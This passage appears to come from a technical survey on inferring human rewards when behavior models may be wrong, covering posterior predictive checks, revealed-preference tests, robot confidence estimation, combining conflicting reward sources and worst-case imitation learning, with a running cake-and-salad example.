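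Cecchi and Palminteri have disputed the comparison. Godara (2026) answers in *Reply to Cecchi and Palminteri* that they applied a model designed for fixed payoff probabilities to games in which the probabilities changed. Godara also says that human behavior deviates from the Bayesian predictions in some ways. The reply's main claim is that researchers who ignore falling learning rates risk overestimating the bias. The simulations seem to support this claim well, whichever model describes people better.

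The difference could matter for reward inference when someone keeps returning to the same restaurant. If they learn well, their loyalty is decent evidence that they prefer it to the others they have tried. If they have confirmation bias, they may have dismissed a restaurant they would enjoy more.

Godara proposes a way to separate the two explanations. Suppose both options pay half the time. The Bayesian learner's estimates approach 0.5, while the biased learner's estimates drift apart and might reach 0.7 for the favorite. The researcher then trains the person separately on a new option that pays 60 percent of the time, and offers a choice between it and the old favorite. The Bayesian learner should tend to choose the new option, and the biased learner the old favorite.

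Another approach is to find a task where the explanations predict opposite patterns. In *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, participants received feedback from sources that were right 50, 75 or 100 percent of the time. The Bayesian models predicted that participants would learn more from negative feedback. Participants instead learned more from positive feedback, relative to how much they learned overall, at all three levels of reliability. So at least in this task, Bayesian learning can't explain the bias toward positive feedback.

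### Information that can break a tie

In the lunch example, the learner needs an observation that a tempted salad lover and a careless cake lover would produce at different rates. The table gives four examples with invented probabilities, each starting from even odds.

| New observation | Probability for a tempted salad lover | Probability for a careless cake lover | New probability of "prefers salad" |
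|---|---|---|---|
| Picks salad when paid to pick salad | 25% | 75% | 0.25 |
| Orders salad a week ahead | 90% | 25% | 0.78 |
| Rates salad above cake after eating both | 90% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Says "salad" when asked | 80% | 40% | 0.67 |

Researchers can test how someone chooses by giving them a task with a known reward, such as paying them to pick salad. If they succeed, that is evidence that they chose cake at lunch because they prefer it, since a tempted person would usually have given in again. Such tasks can separate behavior models that predict different choices in the task, and researchers have tried to learn whole behavior models this way. The tasks can't distinguish between rewards under the same behavior model, because the person is working for the payment. They also require that the person wants the payment and makes the same kinds of mistakes as at lunch, but money may make people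 more careful.

A changed environment can help tell the two candidates apart, since ordering a week ahead weakens the temptation but presumably not the carelessness. It can also separate rewards under a single behavior model. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that if the observed environments differ enough (their transition matrices are linearly independent), the inferred reward will transfer to new environments, even if the learner can't identify it completely.

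However, a pair and its mirror image predict the same behavior in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confident play that he has the only better hand. Most people would think they could tell which after watching her play a hand where she knew Bob's cards, but only because they assume that she tries to get what she wants.

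They suggest that the steps of Alice's decision process could also reveal her motive. For example, she might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it exceeds one half. With a human brain, a researcher would first have to work out what the internal signals stand for.

A new environment can also create new ties between candidates by changing how the person behaves. If someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative ad, they may like the product, or the ad may have overridden their preferences.

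Ratings, comparisons and corrections can help distinguish the candidates when they don't share the bias that affects choices. A rating after the meal is probably less subject to temptation than a choice at the counter. But a rating wouldn't help with someone who never tries the salad because they wrongly believe it contains an ingredient they dislike. They would avoid it at the counter and rate it low on a form, just as someone who dislikes salad would. Telling them what is in the salad could distinguish the two explanations.

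When asked directly, people can explain that they meant to buy salad, which a purchase record can't show. But an answer is also behavior and needs its own model. In the table, 40 percent of cake lovers say "salad" because it sounds healthier. If 80 percent did, the answer would contain no information about the preference. Questions also can't reveal biases that people don't know they have. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people partly overlook their own biases and that question order affects how they judge their own values.

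Combining sources gives stronger evidence if their errors are independent. If someone orders salad a week ahead and also says they prefer it, the odds of "prefers salad" are multiplied by 3.6 × 2 = 7.2, giving a probability of 0.88. But if a wish to appear healthy explains both the order and the answer, the learner should treat them as little more than one observation.

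## Detecting misfit and widening the estimate

A posterior only compares the candidates in the library with each other. Its probabilities add up to 1 even if every candidate predicts the behavior badly, so a probability of 0.99 may belong to the least bad of several poor explanations. To check whether any candidate fits, the learner has to compare the observed behavior with each candidate's predictions.

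### Simulating the record

A common way to do this is a posterior predictive check. For a set of demonstrations, it works as follows:

1. Compute the joint posterior over pairs of reward and behavior model.
2. Draw one pair at random from the posterior.
3. Simulate a person with that reward and behavior model in the situations the real person faced.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Pick a summary of the behavior, such as the number of cake lunches, and see where the real record falls among the simulated ones.

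Suppose the library contains only Model A (noisy choice) and the record shows 30 cakes and 10 salads. The learner is practically certain that the person prefers cake. But under Model A, someone who prefers cake picks salad only 10 percent of the time, so only about 0.5 percent of the simulated records contain ten or more salads. Model A therefore fits this person poorly, which the learner could not detect from the posterior alone.

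The result depends on which summary the researcher picks. If the library also contains Model B (temptation), the simulated records average about 30 cakes, which matches the real record. But suppose the person ate all ten salads in a row, perhaps because of a short diet. Both models treat each lunch as an independent choice, so the simulated records switch between cake and salad about 15 times, while the real one switches at most twice. It therefore helps to check features of the behavior that the models weren't fitted to match.

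*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), a study of how people and language models reason about others, ran such a check on the behavior model that had won its comparison. It simulated 2,000 complete datasets for each group and summarized them by how often participants chose to work, how often they switched, and their average payoff, all on a scale from 0 to 1. It counted a summary as reproduced if more than 97.5 percent of the simulated group averages fell within 0.05 of the real one. Fixing a tolerance in advance makes sense because, with enough data, an ordinary significance test will reject any model that is even slightly wrong.

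Checking a model on the same data it was fitted to is also too lenient. *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (2024) describes a version of the check that fits the model to one part of the data and measures how poorly it explains the rest. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets that the model explains at least as poorly as the held-out data, so a small value suggests misfit. For demonstrations, it would make sense to hold back whole episodes, preferably from situations unlike the others.

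Passing the check doesn't show that the posterior is right. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, notes that an approximate posterior collapsed onto the single best-fitting parameter value might pass perfectly while greatly understating the uncertainty.

### Could any reward explain the choices?

Some tests cover every possible reward at once. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) uses Afriat's theorem, a classic result from economics, to test whether someone's purchases are consistent with maximizing some utility function. Suppose cake costs $1 and salad $2 on Monday, and the person buys two salads. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and the person buys two cakes. Each day they spent $4 when the other day's meal would have cost $2. No utility function that increases with both foods can explain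 this. If the purchases pass the test, the theorem gives a set of utility functions that would explain them. The paper also gives a statistical version of the test for noisy observations.

Afriat's test assumes exact maximization, which is too strict for most people. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, allow for random choice. They test whether there are any utilities w such that

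P(person picks i over j) = F(wᵢ − wⱼ)

for a given function F. If F is the logistic function, this is Boltzmann choice. The test finds the best-fitting utilities and measures how far the observed choice rates are from the predicted ones. With n options and k comparisons of every pair, the smallest deviation that any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. With enough data, cyclic preferences like those that Xing found in Chatbot Arena votes would fail.

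Both tests need choices from varied situations. If prices never change, every record passes Afriat's test, and any choice rate between only two options fits some pair of utilities. Some biases go undetected however varied the situations are. If temptation adds a fixed amount to the apparent utility of cake, the choices fit a Boltzmann model perfectly, but the fitted utilities include the temptation.

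### Confidence in the robot's own hypotheses

A robot that learns from people as it works has to judge each input as it arrives. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot arm that carries cups around a kitchen. Someone pushes the arm down because they want the cup close to the table, but none of the robot's hypotheses about what people care about includes height above the table. An ordinary learner would use the push to judge which of its existing hypotheses is right. Bobu and colleagues want the robot to check first whether any of them is right.

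They model a demonstrated path as

P(path | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × θ·Φ(path)),

where Φ(path) contains feature totals, such as the summed distance from the table, and θ contains the cost the person attaches to each feature. β is the usual rationality constant, but the robot infers it for each θ and uses it as a measure of its own confidence. If β is low for every θ, none of the hypotheses explains the input well. Because rescaling θ is equivalent to changing β, they fix the length of θ at 1 to make values of β comparable.

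If the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ, the robot can stop and ask, or ignore the input. It can also average over β, which makes it cautious automatically. At β = 0, all paths are equally likely whatever the person wants, so the input leaves the robot's beliefs about θ unchanged.

In the first experiment, 12 people guided the arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot considered 19 weightings of three features (efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop) and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100.

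| Instruction to participants | Among the robot's features? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with high confidence, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low confidence in every hypothesis |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | From some demonstrations, high confidence that the person cared about the laptop |
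| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from one demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 |

In the third case, some paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, so a wrong hypothesis about the laptop explained them well. Other participants took the shortest path that avoided their body and ignored the laptop. When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, its confidence fell, though the laptop hypothesis stayed slightly ahead.

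In the second experiment, people corrected the robot by pushing it while it moved. Computing the full posterior would take too long, so the robot estimates β directly from each push:

β ≈ k / (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here u is the push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight on the person's effort. Someone who wants the cup lower and pushes straight down wastes little effort, so β is high. Someone who turns the cup upright may lower the arm by accident. A much smaller push would have lowered it as far, so β is low.

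The robot then converts β into a probability w that the correction concerns a feature it knows about. It does this with data from 12 other people, whose intentions the researchers knew. The update is

new θ = old θ − α × w × (change in features caused by the push),

where α is a step size. The standard method is the special case where w is always 1.

Bobu and colleagues compared the two methods in a study with 12 participants. The robot carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle, and its model either included the relevant feature or lacked it. Estimating β kept the robot's movements significantly closer to the desired ones when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), but made no significant difference when it was included. Participants also reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated β. Without a feature for the angle, the robot still couldn't learn to hold the cup upright,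 but it was less likely to draw false conclusions about the table.

### What carries over to missing behavior models

These experiments test missing rewards and use a Boltzmann-rational behavior model throughout. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing reward from a wrong behavior model. Low confidence can therefore result from either problem, and the researcher can't tell from it whether to add a feature or a bias. In the demonstrations near the table, for example, the robot's cost function favored lowering the cup immediately, but most people lowered it gradually. They may have wanted a smooth movement, which the robot had no feature for, or they may not have been optimizing the way the behavior model describes.

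A researcher could apply the same idea to a library by giving each behavior model its own noise parameter, with a range that includes random choice. If only the noisiest versions keep any probability, the library probably lacks a model that fits the behavior.

However, many biases would not trigger this warning. Model B's salad lover buys cake 75 percent of the time. A Boltzmann learner that can adjust β will wrongly infer that this person prefers cake, with β times the difference in value at about 1.1, half of what Model A assumes. The learner's confidence falls somewhat but stays well above zero. Estimating β works well for behavior that looks erratic under every hypothesis, but badly when a bias pushes behavior in a direction that some other reward would explain, as the laptop explained the paths that avoided the person's body.

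### Finding where the misfit is

Recent work tries to locate the misfit. *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a 2026 follow-up that Bobu co-wrote, gives each feature its own rationality constant:

P(path | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ × θᵢ × Φᵢ(path)).

Here θ is a reward, so there is no minus sign. If the person paid no attention to the laptop, its βᵢ is about 0 and its weight θᵢ has no effect on the likelihood. The robot then can't tell from the demonstrations whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy keeping the cup upright to attend to it. The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations and compares that variation with simulations in which the demonstrator did or didn't optimize the feature. It then asks about the features that seem neglected.

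In most simulated cases, this recovered the reward faster than asking about random features. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, the robot asked for more demonstrations. The learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the neglected feature and worsened by 0.018 when it gave no guidance, on a scale where the best and worst test paths are 1 apart. The effects are small, and the researchers always supplied the right feature, so the study supports asking specific questions but doesn't test the detection step. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes using the same kind of detection to correct the posterior and to direct people's attention when the robot asks them to compare options.

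Behavior can also look irrational because the data omit something the person knew. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which doctors give Treatment A to the 25 percent of patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B to everyone else. If the dataset leaves out blood pressure, standard IRL may infer that Treatment B is better and that doctors make a mistake a quarter of the time. Similarly, a record of 30 cakes and 10 salads could come from someone who always has salad on gym days.

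The method first learns one reward from the recorded information, then keeps it fixed and looks for the smallest adjustment in each episode that would make the actions look optimal. In simulated navigation tasks, standard IRL predicted nearly all actions correctly except where hidden information affected the choice. In the simplest task, it predicted only 68 percent of those actions correctly. The adjustments were concentrated in the same places. Their average size was 1.1 to 1.2 when one hidden yes-or-no fact mattered and 2.7 when two did.

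In intensive care records, the adjustments raised the share of correctly predicted treatments from 63 to 89 percent. That increase means little by itself, since large enough adjustments could reproduce any actions. More usefully, the adjustments more than doubled in size when the researchers hid all the clinical measurements. Benac and colleagues assume that the experts act nearly optimally, so their method would also count a doctor's bias as missing information. Researchers can use the method to find where the model falls short, but they then have to work out why.

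### When two sources disagree

Conflict between the rewards inferred from different sources is another sign of misfit. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. Inferring her preference from what she says gives high confidence in toast, while inferring it from her choices gives high confidence in cake, so at least one inference rests on a wrong assumption. Alice may have said "toast" to impress her friends, or she may eat cake in moments of weakness.

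The standard way to combine independent evidence is to multiply the likelihoods, which works if both observation models are right. If they conflict, every reward has a very low likelihood under at least one of them. Suppose soup is also on the menu, and take these invented numbers:

| Reward | Likelihood of what Alice says | Likelihood of what she eats | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
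| Prefers toast | 0.99 | 0.00001 | 0.0000099 | 0.083 |
| Prefers cake | 0.00001 | 0.99 | 0.0000099 | 0.083 |
| Prefers soup | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.835 |

The learner infers that Alice probably wants soup, although both sources make soup unlikely. All three products are tiny, but dividing them by their sum gives a posterior that looks ordinary. Averaging the two separate posteriors would instead give about 0.495 each for toast and cake. Tiny products don't reliably indicate misfit, because any long record has a tiny likelihood. An easier check is to compute a posterior from each source separately and see whether the two put high probability on different rewards.

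The same comparison is useful for behavior models that use the same data. After four lunches, Models A and B pointed to opposite preferences. Rival accounts of the same choices can be expected to disagree, but the disagreement shows that the researcher's conclusion depends on which model is right.

### Combining conflicting rewards

Krasheninnikov and colleagues start with two reward functions that are linear in known features, and look for a distribution over rewards that is wide enough to allow for errors in either. They want it to have four properties:

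- **Feature-by-feature mixtures.** Each input may have the wrong weight on a few features, so the distribution should include every reward that takes each weight from one input or the other.
- **Intermediate trade-offs.** Suppose Alice can choose between flights that cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours. If one input favors the cheapest and the other the fastest, the distribution should include rewards that favor the two in between.
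- **Agreement.** Where both inputs lead to the same behavior, the rewards in the distribution should lead to it too.
- **Balance.** The behaviors that the two inputs favor should come up about equally often.

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), works with the behavior that each reward produces. To draw one reward from the distribution, it

1. draws a random proportion b between 0 and 1,
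2. simulates a set of trajectories, each from an agent pursuing the first reward with probability b and the second otherwise,
3. runs maximum causal entropy IRL on the whole set as if one person had produced it.

This type of IRL returns a reward whose policy has the same feature counts as the trajectories, and those counts are a mixture of the two inputs' feature counts. Any reward in the distribution therefore leads to behavior "between" that of the inputs. If the true reward is also linear in the features, following any reward in the distribution is at least as good as following the worse input. This guarantee doesn't help if both inputs lead to terrible behavior.

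A variant, MIRD-IF, simulates agents that pursue all the feature-by-feature mixtures, so its distribution is wider. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared both methods with five simpler ones:

| Method | Includes feature mixtures | Includes intermediate trade-offs | Keeps agreed behavior | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two rewards | No | No | Medium | No |
| Gaussian around their midpoint | Yes | Yes | No | No |
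| Weighted averages of the inputs | No | No | Medium | Roughly |
| Weighted averages of the feature mixtures | Yes | Yes | Weak | Roughly |
| Feature mixtures, equally likely | Yes | No | Weak | Yes |
| MIRD | No | No | Strong | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes |

"Strong" means that the distribution keeps any single aspect of behavior the inputs agree on. "Medium" means that it keeps the agreed behavior only if the inputs agree on everything, and "weak" means that it does so only if all the feature mixtures agree as well. No method has all four properties in their strong form.

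They tested the trade-off between caution and usefulness in a small simulated kitchen. The agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast, and none of these steps is reversible. It pursues reward but avoids actions that would reduce its ability to satisfy other rewards in the distribution. In one test, the first input assigned a reward of 3 to cake and 1 to pasta, and the second assigned 3 to toast and 1 to pasta. With MIRD, the agent made dough, which is useful for both cake and toast. With MIRD-IF, it left the flour unused, because one of the mixtures combines the first input's zero for toast with the second input's zero for cake, so pasta has the highest reward.

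Which behavior is better depends on what went wrong with the inputs. If one input is entirely right, making dough is useful progress. If each has one wrong number, the person may want pasta, and making dough uses up the flour needed for it.

A distribution can also be too wide to be useful. When both inputs favored cake, every method except the Gaussian led the agent to bake one. The Gaussian gave so much probability to the person disliking cake that the agent didn't bake it. When one input assigned value to toast and the other assigned a smaller value to cake, MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to make the agent choose toast just because its value was larger, but sometimes the agent did nothing.

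The evidence for MIRD comes from one toy environment with known dynamics, and the method has to solve a full IRL problem for every reward it draws. It also starts from two single rewards, so it discards any uncertainty within each source. A researcher could apply it to behavior models by using the most probable reward under each as an input. With Models A and B, the inputs would be "prefers cake" and "prefers salad", and the result would be split about evenly between them no matter how many lunches were recorded. A risk-averse planner could then avoid actions that are very bad under either reward. But because the method doesn't use the evidence about which model is right, the result would stay split even if one model described the person perfectly.

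### A perfect fit with the wrong reward

In the 40-lunch example, averaging Models A and B led the learner to infer that a careless cake lover preferred salad. The favored combination, Model B with a preference for salad, predicts the 75 percent cake rate exactly. Its simulated records center on 30 cakes, so a posterior predictive check does not detect the error, and adding noise would make the fit worse.

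Model A fails the check, as the first calculation in this section showed, but only Model A leads to the right preference. A researcher who removed every candidate that fits badly would keep only Model B and lose the disagreement between the two models, which was the only sign that something might be wrong.

Checks of fit are more useful when the data include situations where a wrong candidate predicts badly. Suppose the person places ten orders, each a week in advance, when temptation is weak. With the probabilities assumed earlier, Model B's salad lover would order salad about nine times, while this careless cake lover would order it two or three times. The salad lover would order salad three times or fewer in only about one in 100,000 such sets, so a check that included the advance orders would almost certainly expose the error.

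## Worst case over demonstrators who match the observed averages

Averaging protects only against the behavior models in the library. A worst-case method needs no library, because the learner keeps a few averages from the demonstrations, usually the feature counts, and considers every policy that would produce the same averages. These policies are called the ambiguity set. The learner then looks for the policy that performs best against the least favorable member of this set.

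Chen, Monfort and colleagues set this up as a game in 2016, in *Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer*. Bashiri, Ziebart and Zhang (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, developed it further and write it as

min over π̂ of max over π̌ ∈ Ξ of L(π̂, π̌).

- π̂ is the learner's policy.
- π̌ is a possible demonstrator, which an imaginary adversary picks to make the learner's loss as large as possible.
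- Ξ is the ambiguity set. It contains each policy π̌ whose expected feature total, E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)], equals the average in the demonstrations. The vector φ holds the features of a state and action.
- L is the imitation loss, which measures how much the two policies' behavior differs, for example by the average distance between their positions.

If the real demonstrator is in the set, the learner's loss against them can't exceed its loss against the worst member. Chen and colleagues prove that if the set contains the demonstrator's policy with probability at least 1 − α, the learner's expected loss exceeds the value of the game with probability at most α. This guarantee doesn't require the demonstrator to be rational or to follow any known behavior model. But it applies only to imitation and provides no information about what the demonstrator wants.

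### Cake, salad and coffee

Suppose a person eats 40 lunches, 30 with cake and 10 with salad, and drinks coffee at 20 of the lunches. The learner keeps two features, the share of lunches with cake (75 percent) and the share with coffee (50 percent).

| Demonstrator | Cake | Coffee | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses food and drink independently | 75% | 50% | Yes |
| Has coffee only with cake | 75% | 50% | Yes |
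| Has coffee with every salad and a third of the cakes | 75% | 50% | Yes |
| Model A's cake lover, with coffee half the time | 90% | 50% | No |
| Model B's salad lover ordering a week ahead, with coffee half the time | 10% | 50% | No |

Every policy in the set has exactly the observed cake rate, but the pairing of food and drink can vary because the learner discarded that information. The careless cake lover and the tempted salad lover follow the same policy, so they count as one member of the set.

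When the loss is the log loss of the learner's predictions, the prediction with the lowest worst-case loss treats food and drink as independent. It gives a probability of 0.375 to each of the two cake lunches (with and without coffee) and 0.125 to each of the two salad lunches. Its expected log loss is 1.26 for every demonstrator in the set. A learner that predicted coffee only with cake would have an expected loss of 1.04 if that were true, but an infinite expected loss for any demonstrator in the set who ever has coffee with salad.

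### Maximum entropy as a worst case

The independent prediction is also the one with the highest entropy among all distributions with these averages. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, give a short proof that this is no coincidence. The maximum-entropy distribution always has the form

ln p(x) = constant + w · (features of x),

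which here is −2.08 + 1.10 × (1 if cake) + 0 × (1 if coffee). The expected log loss therefore depends on the demonstrator only through the average features, and those are the same for the whole set. Any other prediction has a higher loss against the maximum-entropy demonstrator, who is also in the set, so its worst case must be worse.

Bashiri and colleagues apply this result to whole trajectories. With log loss, the learner's best policy gives each trajectory a probability proportional to exp(w · its feature total), which is the model behind maximum entropy IRL. Ziebart's 2010 thesis introduced the causal version, for people who learn about the world as they act, and he had already noted there that the method minimizes worst-case log loss. So anyone who uses maximum entropy IRL is already using a worst-case method. It remains common. For example, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning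 for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends it to large populations of interacting agents.

The maximum entropy model of behavior can therefore be read either as a claim that people choose at random in a particular way or as a precaution by a learner that knows only some averages. Both readings lead to the same policy and weights, but the precaution is easier to defend. Grünwald and Dawid don't take a position on whether anyone should reason this way. They note that worst-case methods have problems and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating.

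### Where the reward comes from

The weights w are first introduced to solve the game. The matching constraint is awkward, so the learner removes it and adds w to the adversary's objective for each unit of a feature. It then adjusts these weights, which are Lagrange multipliers, until the adversary's best choice has the observed averages anyway. An adversary with this added term behaves like someone whose reward function is w · φ, so *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) interprets the multipliers as reward weights.

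In the lunch example, log loss gives cake a weight of 1.10 and coffee a weight of 0. If the loss instead counts how often the learner's food differs from the demonstrator's, the learner's best policy is to pick cake every time, which is wrong at a quarter of the lunches. Above a cake rate of one half, each additional cake the adversary picks removes one mismatch. The adversary will choose a rate of 75 percent only if each cake also adds exactly 1 to the adversary's score, so the weight on cake is 1. The two losses lead to different policies, but both imply that the person prefers cake.

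The general game is hard to solve in its original form. Chen and colleagues let each player mix deterministic policies, and with 10 states, two actions and 10 steps there are 2¹⁰⁰ of these, or about 10³⁰. Bashiri and colleagues describe each player by how often they are in each state and take each action at each step, which takes only 200 numbers. If the loss adds up over states and actions, the game becomes

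min over w of max over Q of min over P of [Σₜ pₜᵀ L qₜ + w · (feature counts of Q − observed feature counts)],

where P and Q are the learner's and the demonstrator's frequencies, with pₜ and qₜ for step t, and L is now a table of losses. Everything here is linear in P when Q is fixed, and the other way round. The only other constraint is that the frequencies are possible in the environment, meaning that the share of people in a state at one step equals the share whose last action led there. That is linear too, so the problem is convex and has no misleading local optima. The feature counts would not be linear in the policies themselves, since the chance of reaching a late state is a product of many earlier choice probabilities. Dividing the frequency of each action by the total for its state gives back a policy.

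Maximum entropy IRL is a special case of the game, but the new way to solve the game doesn't cover it because log loss doesn't have this additive form.

Exact matching is also too strict for small samples. With 40 lunches, the observed cake rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the person's true policy will usually be slightly outside the set. Bashiri and colleagues' algorithm penalizes large weights, which in effect allows some mismatch, with a penalty that grows with the square of the mismatch.

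### Noisy drivers on a highway

The main experiment in Bashiri and colleagues' 2021 paper uses a simulated three-lane highway. The car can change lanes and drive at up to four times the speed of the traffic. The features are its speed, its lane and the distances to the nearest cars ahead and behind in each lane. The demonstrations came from a maximum entropy policy, a noisy version of optimal driving. Bashiri and colleagues compared their method with three others: maximum margin planning, which looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations better than all alternatives by a margin; Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, an early feature-matching method; and LEARCH, a relative of maximum margin planning.

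Bashiri and colleagues scored each method by its misprediction rate (how often its action differed from the optimal one) and its value difference (how much true reward its policy lost compared with the optimal policy). Their method did very well by both measures on the original highway and on four new random ones. Maximum margin planning and the projection algorithm got worse as the number of examples increased. Bashiri and colleagues explain that these two methods handle suboptimal demonstrations badly, and that more examples make it more apparent that the demonstrations are suboptimal.

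This is decent evidence that the method handles random noise, but weaker evidence for the game itself, for three reasons. First, the demonstrations had exactly the kind of noise that maximum entropy IRL assumes, but the three competitors didn't include that method, so the experiment can't show whether the more general game improves on it. Second, the loss was drawn at random. A loss based on distance beat a random one in a separate grid-world test, so the highway results might have been better with a loss that suited driving. Third, to be fair to methods that produce deterministic policies, Bashiri and colleagues scored the optimal policy for the inferred reward weights. The worst-case guarantee covers the learner's own policy in the game, not the one they scored.

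Chen and colleagues tested the game's policy on a real person, the operator of a camera at high school basketball games. They trained on 23 recorded sequences and predicted the camera's angle in another 23, with lower error than several kinds of linear regression. Because they were predicting the operator's movements, they did not need to infer what the operator was trying to achieve.

### When a bias shifts the averages

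Random noise mostly blurs the averages, but a systematic bias shifts them in a particular direction. Temptation raises the salad lover's cake rate to 75 percent, and the learner builds the set around that figure. The set therefore excludes the mostly salad diet this person would endorse.

The guarantee still holds here because the tempted salad lover's actual policy is in the set, and the learner imitates it about as well as promised. But the learner gives cake a weight of 1.10, which is the same mistake that a Boltzmann learner with an adjustable β makes. The adversary can choose any policy with the right averages, but it can't represent the possibility that the person dislikes what they are doing.

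What the learner does with its result makes a big difference here. Give each person a reward of 1 when they get the lunch they prefer and 0 otherwise:

| Person | Their own average reward | Learner that reproduces the averages | Learner that maximizes the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless cake lover | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Tempted salad lover | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues explain the middle columns with an older result. If the true reward is linear in the features, any policy with the same average feature counts as the demonstrator earns exactly the same reward, however biased the demonstrator is. Maximizing the inferred reward, however, can remove the few good choices the demonstrator made. When a researcher suspects a systematic bias, matching the averages is probably safer than maximizing the inferred reward.

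This protection depends on having the right features. Someone who has coffee only with cake may hate coffee with salad, and a reward for the combination is not linear in the two separate features. The independent policy would serve them coffee with salad at one lunch in eight.

More detailed features can also expose a bias. Suppose the learner counts cake at the counter separately from cake ordered a week ahead, and the person orders cake in advance only 10 percent of the time. Under log loss, the weight on cake is 1.10 at the counter and −2.20 in advance. These weights conflict, and the game provides no way to tell which one reflects what the person wants. A researcher has to choose between them using a belief about temptation that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

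### Successors that guard against changed dynamics

Much recent work on robust imitation takes the worst case over the environment. *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (Agrawal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) keeps the demonstrator's policy fixed while an adversary picks the transition probabilities from a range around the observed ones. Agrawal and colleagues trained simulated walking robots on expert data, then changed gravity, joint stiffness or motor strength. Their policies mostly held up better than plain imitation and an earlier robust method, though less so for one robot under extra friction and damping. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) uses the same setup, except that the learner picks a task description and gets its policy from a pretrained model. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation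 Learning*, add safety constraints and test their method on a simulated drone.

These methods could help a robot whose body or surroundings differ from the demonstrator's. They don't protect against a biased demonstrator, because their goal is to copy the demonstrator's policy. Agrawal and colleagues warn that their method may pass on biases in the expert data.

### Successors that guard against an imperfect demonstrator

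*Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) presents an early related method for discarding bad demonstrations. The method combines feature matching with a weight for each demonstration, and chooses the weights that make the resulting policy least random. In a small grid world, it gave all the weight to two correct demonstrations and none to the misleading ones. In two standard control tasks, it failed once misleading demonstrations outnumbered correct ones. The same problem would arise with a person who is tempted every day, because none of their demonstrations would be unbiased.

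Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, object to matching averages in the first place, because it only ensures that the learner does as well as the demonstrator on average. Their method, which Ziebart co-wrote, aims to beat each demonstration on every cost feature at once. For a trajectory ξ and a demonstration ξ̃, it minimizes

Σₖ max(0, αₖ × (fₖ(ξ) − fₖ(ξ̃)) + 1),

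where fₖ is the total of cost feature k and αₖ sets the margin. If this sum is zero, ξ is better than the demonstration whatever the weights on the costs are, as long as none is negative.

Shah and colleagues tested the method on Lunar Lander with demonstrations from non-expert human players, whose average score was 173. One version of the method averaged 193. Of the other four versions, one averaged 6 and three had negative averages, as did all five competing methods. The method can improve on a biased person if the researcher knows which direction is better for each feature. That assumption is reasonable for landing a spacecraft gently, but in the lunch example, knowing whether cake is good or bad would already answer the question.

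Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the set of demonstrators with a set of rewards. For each demonstrator, the researcher declares a number ε and keeps every reward for which

(best achievable reward) − (the demonstrator's reward) ≤ ε.

The learner then keeps only the rewards that pass for all demonstrators. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that this can narrow the set to the right rewards even if nobody behaves nearly optimally, provided the demonstrators are varied enough and every ε is large enough to keep the true reward in the set. They also construct cases where their set narrows to the right rewards while maximum entropy IRL keeps a fixed error, even when that method is given each demonstrator's noise level.

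In the lunch example, the rewards for cake and salad are scaled to be nonnegative and sum to 1. If only salad has value, someone who buys cake 75 percent of the time falls 0.75 short of the best possible reward. A researcher who declares ε = 0.25 for this person would rule out the possibility that only salad has value, and the value of salad could exceed that of cake by at most 0.33 (0.67 against 0.33). Declaring ε = 0.75 allows for strong temptation, but the lunches then rule out no rewards. The researcher can treat advance orders as a second demonstrator with a smaller ε, since temptation is weak there. If 90 percent of those orders are salad and ε = 0.1, the value of cake can exceed that of salad by at most 0.11, which rules out a strong preference for cake.

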